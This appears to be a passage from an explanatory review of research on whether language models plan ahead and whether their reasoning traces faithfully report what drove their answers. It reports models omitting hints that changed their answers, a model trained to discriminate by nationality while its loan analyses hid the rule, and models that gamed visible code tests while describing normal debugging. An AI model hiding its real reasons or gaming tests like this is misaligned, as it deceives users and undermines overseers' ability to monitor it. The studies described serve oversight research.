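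The researchers tested five Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions like this one. They also gave the models a counting task in which some animals leave and the model has to say how many remain, writing "is" before "1" and "are" before any other number. The table shows the results for the less common form in each task, which a model can't get right by defaulting to the more common one.

| Model size | Wrote "an" when needed | Wrote "is" when needed | Features for the planned noun |
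|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never | Seldom active |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Far fewer active when it failed |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Far fewer active when it failed |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many active either way |

The small models could do the subtraction but failed to choose the matching verb in time, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

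When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, models that had correctly written "an" became less likely to do so. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither switching off the noun's features nor boosting them had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

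The "an accountant" example may not show planning, because the phrase is so common that the model could treat it as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". The look-ahead in both tasks covers only a word or two, and it didn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the models had few planning features, and changing those features had little effect.

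### Planning a rhyme

Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead, because the writer has a whole line in which to prepare for the last word. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) summarise in *What's the plan?* Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

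The researchers found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as the end, dropping a comparison that suits a rabbit but not a habit. These results meet both conditions for latent planning. The researchers also made the line end with "green" by inserting a feature for that word. But the study used few examples, and outsiders can't repeat it because Claude's weights are private.

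Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3 models, using 985 first lines with thinking switched off. Qwen3-14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. But the larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picked up the sound it had to match.

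The researchers then steered the models, changing their activations to push the output in a chosen direction. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The middle of the line often changed too. To test whether the new middle prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and let the steered model finish the line. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the old middle as after the new one, so the researchers found no strong backward planning.

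Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They used a simpler steering method, in which they averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over lines with another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

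In another test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model complete the line without the first line or any steering. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, models produced the new rhyme almost as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines, except in the models that rhymed worst.

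This is probably the more sensitive test. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model finished the line, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after any middle. But a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test with very little planning. For example, the words "bathed in a golden" make "light" likely, and the model could have chosen them just before the end. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, which influenced the next word mainly towards the end of the line. Both studies therefore suggest that in these models the rhyme usually begins to shape the wording late in the line.

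### A plan that the model doesn't use

For most of their models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme only by steering at the last word of the first line. That makes the result harder to interpret, because steering there is a little like replacing the word in the prompt. If steering makes a model's activations at "wing" resemble those for "night", the model can write most of the second line without a plan, then use those activations to find a rhyme for "night".

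The line break is a better place to look for a stored plan because it isn't part of the word to be rhymed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, comparing the information a probe can read at the line break with the information the model uses. They trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the line break clearly did better than probes at the first word of the second line. On this evidence alone, these models appear to form a plan before starting the line.

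The researchers then used activation patching on two prompts, one ending with "a sudden sense of fright" and the other with "a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the second run into the first at one token, across all layers, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often patching produced the other rhyme in four of the models.

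| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break worked at most 7% of the time. Several of these models had a readable rhyme at the line break but relied on the original word instead. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

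Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that information about the rhyme is at the last word in the early layers and moves to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Patching only the route through five attention heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. A failed patch also doesn't prove that a model never uses the information at the line break. The original word was still in the text, so a model that normally uses both sources could have relied on that word instead. But the experiment does show that a successful probe can be misleading, because Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B would both seem to plan at the line break if they were judged by probes alone.

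### Words that Claude has in mind

Anthropic has since developed a way to look for unwritten plans without training a probe for each one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It translates activations from partway through the network into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, either now or later:

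lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J h ) )

Here h is the activations at one token in one layer. J measures how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W turns final-layer activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, norm adjusts their scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J, the formula would be the older logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model could put into words in general, not just what it is about to output in one context.

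At any moment, at most about 25 of these words are strongly active. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small sets of words can account for. It makes up at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the representation of "fight" for that of "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". So the planned word affected the word before it, as backward planning requires. However, this is a single example. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so it doesn't show how early in the line the plan began to affect the wording.

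Researchers have more evidence for unwritten steps of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to think of a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

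The J-space may also help explain why probes can mislead. For 90 similar questions, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken step from average activations, much as a simple probe would, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the rest, which was several times larger, changed it only 28% of the time. A probe could therefore pick up mostly information that has relatively little effect on the answer.

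Claude can also write one thing while working on another. In one test, it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The lens doesn't reveal everything that prepares later text, though, so an empty readout is weak evidence that the model isn't preparing. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the current line's length to know where to break it. No line length appeared in the J-space during this task, and changing the numbers in the J-space didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length directly, the number appeared, and changing it changed the answer. According to Anthropic, Claude still conversed normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

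### What this means for a written plan

A written plan can add to the model's internal planning, repeat it or omit it. The clearest unwritten plans in these experiments concern a single word or a short phrase such as "morning light". None of them resembles keeping a running total across seven dinners, so a trace that records the total after each meal probably helps the model do something it would struggle to do without writing.

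When a plan is simple, the written version is likely to repeat what the model was already likely to do. Probes can partly predict the number of steps in a maths solution before the model starts writing. If a trace then opens with "I'll do this in four steps", the sentence may only state what was already likely. Writing "four" could still matter, because it may commit the model to a number that was previously only likely.

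The spider question shows how a model could reach and use an intermediate idea without writing it, leaving a trace that skips to the conclusion or contains something else. The exchanges in Claude illustrate this possibility, but they involved only short answers and one or two hidden steps. The rhyme experiments gave the models no trace, so they can't show whether a model that is free to write its plan down also makes another that it doesn't write.

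In the invented week of dinners, Saturday is roast chicken and Sunday is soup from the leftovers. The model may have planned the soup first and chosen the roast to supply it, which would be backward planning. Or it may have written "roast chicken" for no special reason and then added soup to use the leftovers. The trace would read the same either way. To test for backward planning, researchers could look for a representation of the soup before the model writes Saturday's dinner, remove it, and count how often the roast disappears from the menu.

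## Does the trace report what influenced the answer?

A model can follow its trace closely even when the trace omits the deciding factor in its answer. In the week of dinners, the model could have dropped the hummus because of an earlier complaint from the user, not because of the tahini. Researchers rarely know everything that influenced an answer, so they usually add an influence themselves and check whether the trace mentions it.

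### The hint test

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the cue.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions, the influence rate is 30%. If the traces for 18 of those 30 questions acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate, which most papers call faithfulness, is 18/30, or 60%. The other 12 traces give some other reason for the answer.

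A few of the 30 switches may be due to chance. If another 6 answers switched to the two unhinted wrong options, then about 3 of the 30 probably switched by chance too, and their traces are accurate in not attributing the answer to the hint.

The test also excludes questions where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. When Du and colleagues added a cue to 100 questions, the model switched to the suggested answer on 58, had already given that answer on 37 and kept a different answer on 5. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even on those 37 questions. It therefore seems to have changed how the model reached its answer on questions that a standard hint test would have excluded.

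Scoring the traces also takes judgement. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) has a language model judge whether each trace uses the hint to reach or justify the answer, mentions the hint without using it, or never refers to it. Discussing the hinted option on its merits doesn't count as mentioning the hint. If the model has switched its answer to the hinted option, a trace that mentions the hint and dismisses it is arguably more misleading than one that never mentions it, but a simple count of mentions would score the first as faithful.

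Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, attributes the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by putting the correct answer to every worked example in the same position, and found that models followed such patterns without mentioning them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this design is observational, because the researchers compared similar cases rather than editing the traces.

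Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to thinking models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

### Twelve models and five kinds of hint

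Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight thinking models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Five of the hints were text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method counted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

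| Model | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

The average over the 12 models was 69.7% with Claude as judge and 82.6% with the other method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young writes that the models' rankings remain stable. The type of hint explains much of the disagreement.

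| Hint | Cases | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

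Nearly every trace that followed the professor mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. The overall average also depends on the mix of hints, because the two most often acknowledged hints make up 59% of the cases. Weighting all five hints equally would lower Claude's average from 69.7% to 63.3%.

Young suggests that models may avoid admitting that they deferred to an expert or to their own past answers, whereas training encourages them to flag cheating. Young doesn't test this explanation but cites a related result. Cornish and Rogers found that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

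R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the version of the model and the standard for acknowledgement may also have differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of R1. Across the 12 models, size had little relation to the rate. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had higher rates than older ones in the same family, which Young attributes to training, though the models also differ in other ways.

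A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a model that has to select one option has little reason to discuss a professor in its response. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the response will miss most of the acknowledgements.

Whether a trace mentions a cue also depends on where and how the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models that tailored their answers to someone's preference. In 12 of them, traces more often mentioned a preference that the user had only implied than one that a tool's output had stated outright. The implied preference is closer to ordinary chat, where users often reveal what they want without stating it.

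### A preference learned in training

Training can also give a model a preference that isn't in any prompt. *Do models say what they learn?*, which its authors call preliminary and incomplete, tested whether a model would state such a preference in its reasoning. The researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, write an analysis of each application and then recommend approval or rejection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and for following the format. The content of the analysis did not affect the reward.

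The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but its analysis never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application.

In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old administrator spends $1,090 a year more than he earns. The analysis treats this as a minor concern when he is Canadian and a serious risk when he is American. Each analysis looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that nationality affected the assessment.

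The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality. They swapped the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace unchanged and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore seems to have worked mainly by slanting the analysis in the trace, which then led to the recommendation but gave the wrong reason for it.

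The researchers suggest that the model rarely wrote openly nationality-based reasoning, so reinforcement learning had almost none to strengthen. Earlier training may have taught it to avoid such reasoning, and its instructions were to judge whether the applicant would repay. The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, such as age and occupation. The model still seldom stated the rule, except when the rule was to approve people whose income exceeded their expenses, which is an ordinary reason to approve a loan.

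### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition of faithfulness that doesn't depend on planting a hint. Information in the prompt P can reach the answer A through the trace C, written P → C → A, or it can bypass the trace, written P → A. A faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
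- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer beyond what is in the trace, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

H(A | C) is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace. It is 0 bits if the trace settles the answer and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely options. I(P; A | C) is the further drop in uncertainty when that person also learns the prompt:

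I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Suppose a trace leaves two options equally likely, but a hint in the prompt makes the model choose one of them 90% of the time. Uncertainty about the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits of information bypassed the trace.

A trace can meet one condition and fail another. It might contain a full solution that the model doesn't use, or it might change the answer but omit another factor that influenced it.

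Even all three together don't guarantee an honest account. The loan analyses come fairly close to meeting them, since the slanted text largely determined the recommendation and changing the nationality in the prompt usually made no further difference. Information about nationality passed through the trace, but a reader of one trace couldn't recognise it. A trace that ends by stating the answer will also usually pass the sufficiency test, however the model reached that answer.

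To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the representation of each token. If g is that sensitivity,

prompt share = sum of g over the prompt / sum of g over all tokens

trace share = sum of g over the trace / sum of g over all tokens

A low prompt share suggests that the trace is complete, and a high trace share suggests that it is necessary. Each share is a sum over tokens, so a long trace may get a larger share just because it has more of them. The researchers estimate sufficiency by measuring how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when given only the trace.

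They also tried blocking the answer's attention to the prompt or the trace and measuring how much the answer's probabilities changed. These measures were less reliable, especially when the model was nearly certain of its answer.

As a check, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 in 54.3%. The sensitivity and entropy measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the measure based on blocking the trace ranked it as less faithful. This is only modest support, because a random ranking would put two models in the right order half the time.

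### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues also tested four changes to reinforcement learning. All four keep the same rewards and alter only how the model learns from them:

- Update mask: answer tokens can't attend to the prompt while the system calculates the update.
- Gradient mask: answer tokens can attend to the prompt, but the update can't strengthen those connections.
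- CoT Gradient: only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to the change in the model's weights.
- FACT: the system disturbs the model's representation of the prompt, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from prompts that each included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom wrote the guessed number in its trace. All four changes made the number appear much more often. However, a model that follows the guess and writes its answer in the trace will write that number even if it never mentions the professor. In a further test that supports the result, the researchers altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace. Under ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt. With three of the four changes, it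 depended at least about as much on the trace as on the prompt.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to list the expected outputs instead of fixing the program, passing almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described normal debugging and almost never revealed the shortcut. The gradient mask didn't help, but the other three changes made the traces reveal the shortcut much more often, although the models still used it.

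CoT Gradient had a similar effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but its traces were more likely to reflect them. Its accuracy without hints was unchanged.

Making the answer depend on the trace doesn't guarantee that the trace is readable. The update mask blocks the direct route from prompt to answer, but the trace's tokens can still attend to the prompt. Their activations could therefore carry information about a hint that doesn't appear in the trace's text.

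### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced a detector called VERITAS. It uses the Jacobian lens, the tool behind the J-space, in five steps:

1. Run a question and its trace through an open-weight model, recording activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
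2. Pair faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, and average the difference between their activations for each layer and each fifth of the trace.
3. Use the lens to find words that correspond to those differences.
4. Measure how strongly a new trace's activations match those words, where the matches occur and how they change.
5. Feed these measurements to a simple classifier, which labels the trace faithful or unfaithful.

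In faithful traces, words about the question and its context stayed prominent, and words about checking became more prominent later. In unfaithful traces, the context words faded early, leaving mostly words about explaining and reporting.

The table shows results with Qwen3-4B as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 50%. The probe reads the activations at the trace's last token.

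| Questions | Small language-model judge | Probe | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| Algebra | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 57.1% | 55.9% | 76.8% |
| Biomedicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 64.1% |

The comparison with the judges favors VERITAS, because the judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the VERITAS figures come from whichever settings scored best. More importantly, other models wrote most of the traces, so the activations mostly show how a small model processes a finished trace, not how the model that wrote it reached its answer. The detector may be picking up signs of unfaithfulness in the text that the judges missed.

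When the researchers trained VERITAS on one of the last four kinds of question and tested it on another, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy. This figure understates the loss, because a fall from 72% to 64% preserves 89% of the accuracy but removes over a third of the advantage over guessing.

### What an omission means

Hint tests are artificial because users seldom include the answer in their questions, but models also reason unfaithfully without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The paper classes 16.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs as unfaithful, 7.0% of ChatGPT-4o's and 5.3% of R1's. A consistent lean towards yes or no is harder to explain as a mistake than a single contradictory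 pair.

A hint test is harder to run on open-ended requests. Suppose a model writes 100 dinner menus and 40 include hummus. When the user has complained about hummus, only 2 of 100 include it. The complaint removed hummus from about 38 menus, but nobody can tell which 38, because about 60 of the menus would have left it out anyway. If only 30 traces mention the complaint, at least 8 menus changed without any acknowledgement. If 50 mention it, the test can't show whether any menus changed without acknowledgement.

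Another objection is that a trace can omit an influence without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many traces per question and calculated faithful@k, which counts a success if at least one of k traces is faithful. With a professor's hint, one small Gemma model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, which suggests that many of its single traces were just incomplete. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra samples barely helped with hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. A user also reads only one trace, and even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would mention it 89% of the time.

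An omission isn't evidence of deception either, because there may be no single moment when the model relies on the hint and could report doing so. Macar and colleagues point out that a hint could act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Conversely, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that making a model acknowledge a cue more often doesn't necessarily make its traces more faithful, since it may mention a cue it didn't use.

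Traces may also be more informative when a task needs them. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it would struggle to do a long calculation that way. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that demand memory or planning. Its experiments suggest that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links a trace's causal role to the difficulty of the task.

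This is a good reason not to apply the rates from hint tests to every kind of reasoning. But a model that needs its trace for a calculation can still leave out why it chose that calculation. The loan analyses shaped the recommendations without revealing the rule behind them, and a written plan could likewise shape a chat response without revealing a preference learned in training. Developers also can't assume that traces will stay as informative as they are now. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.
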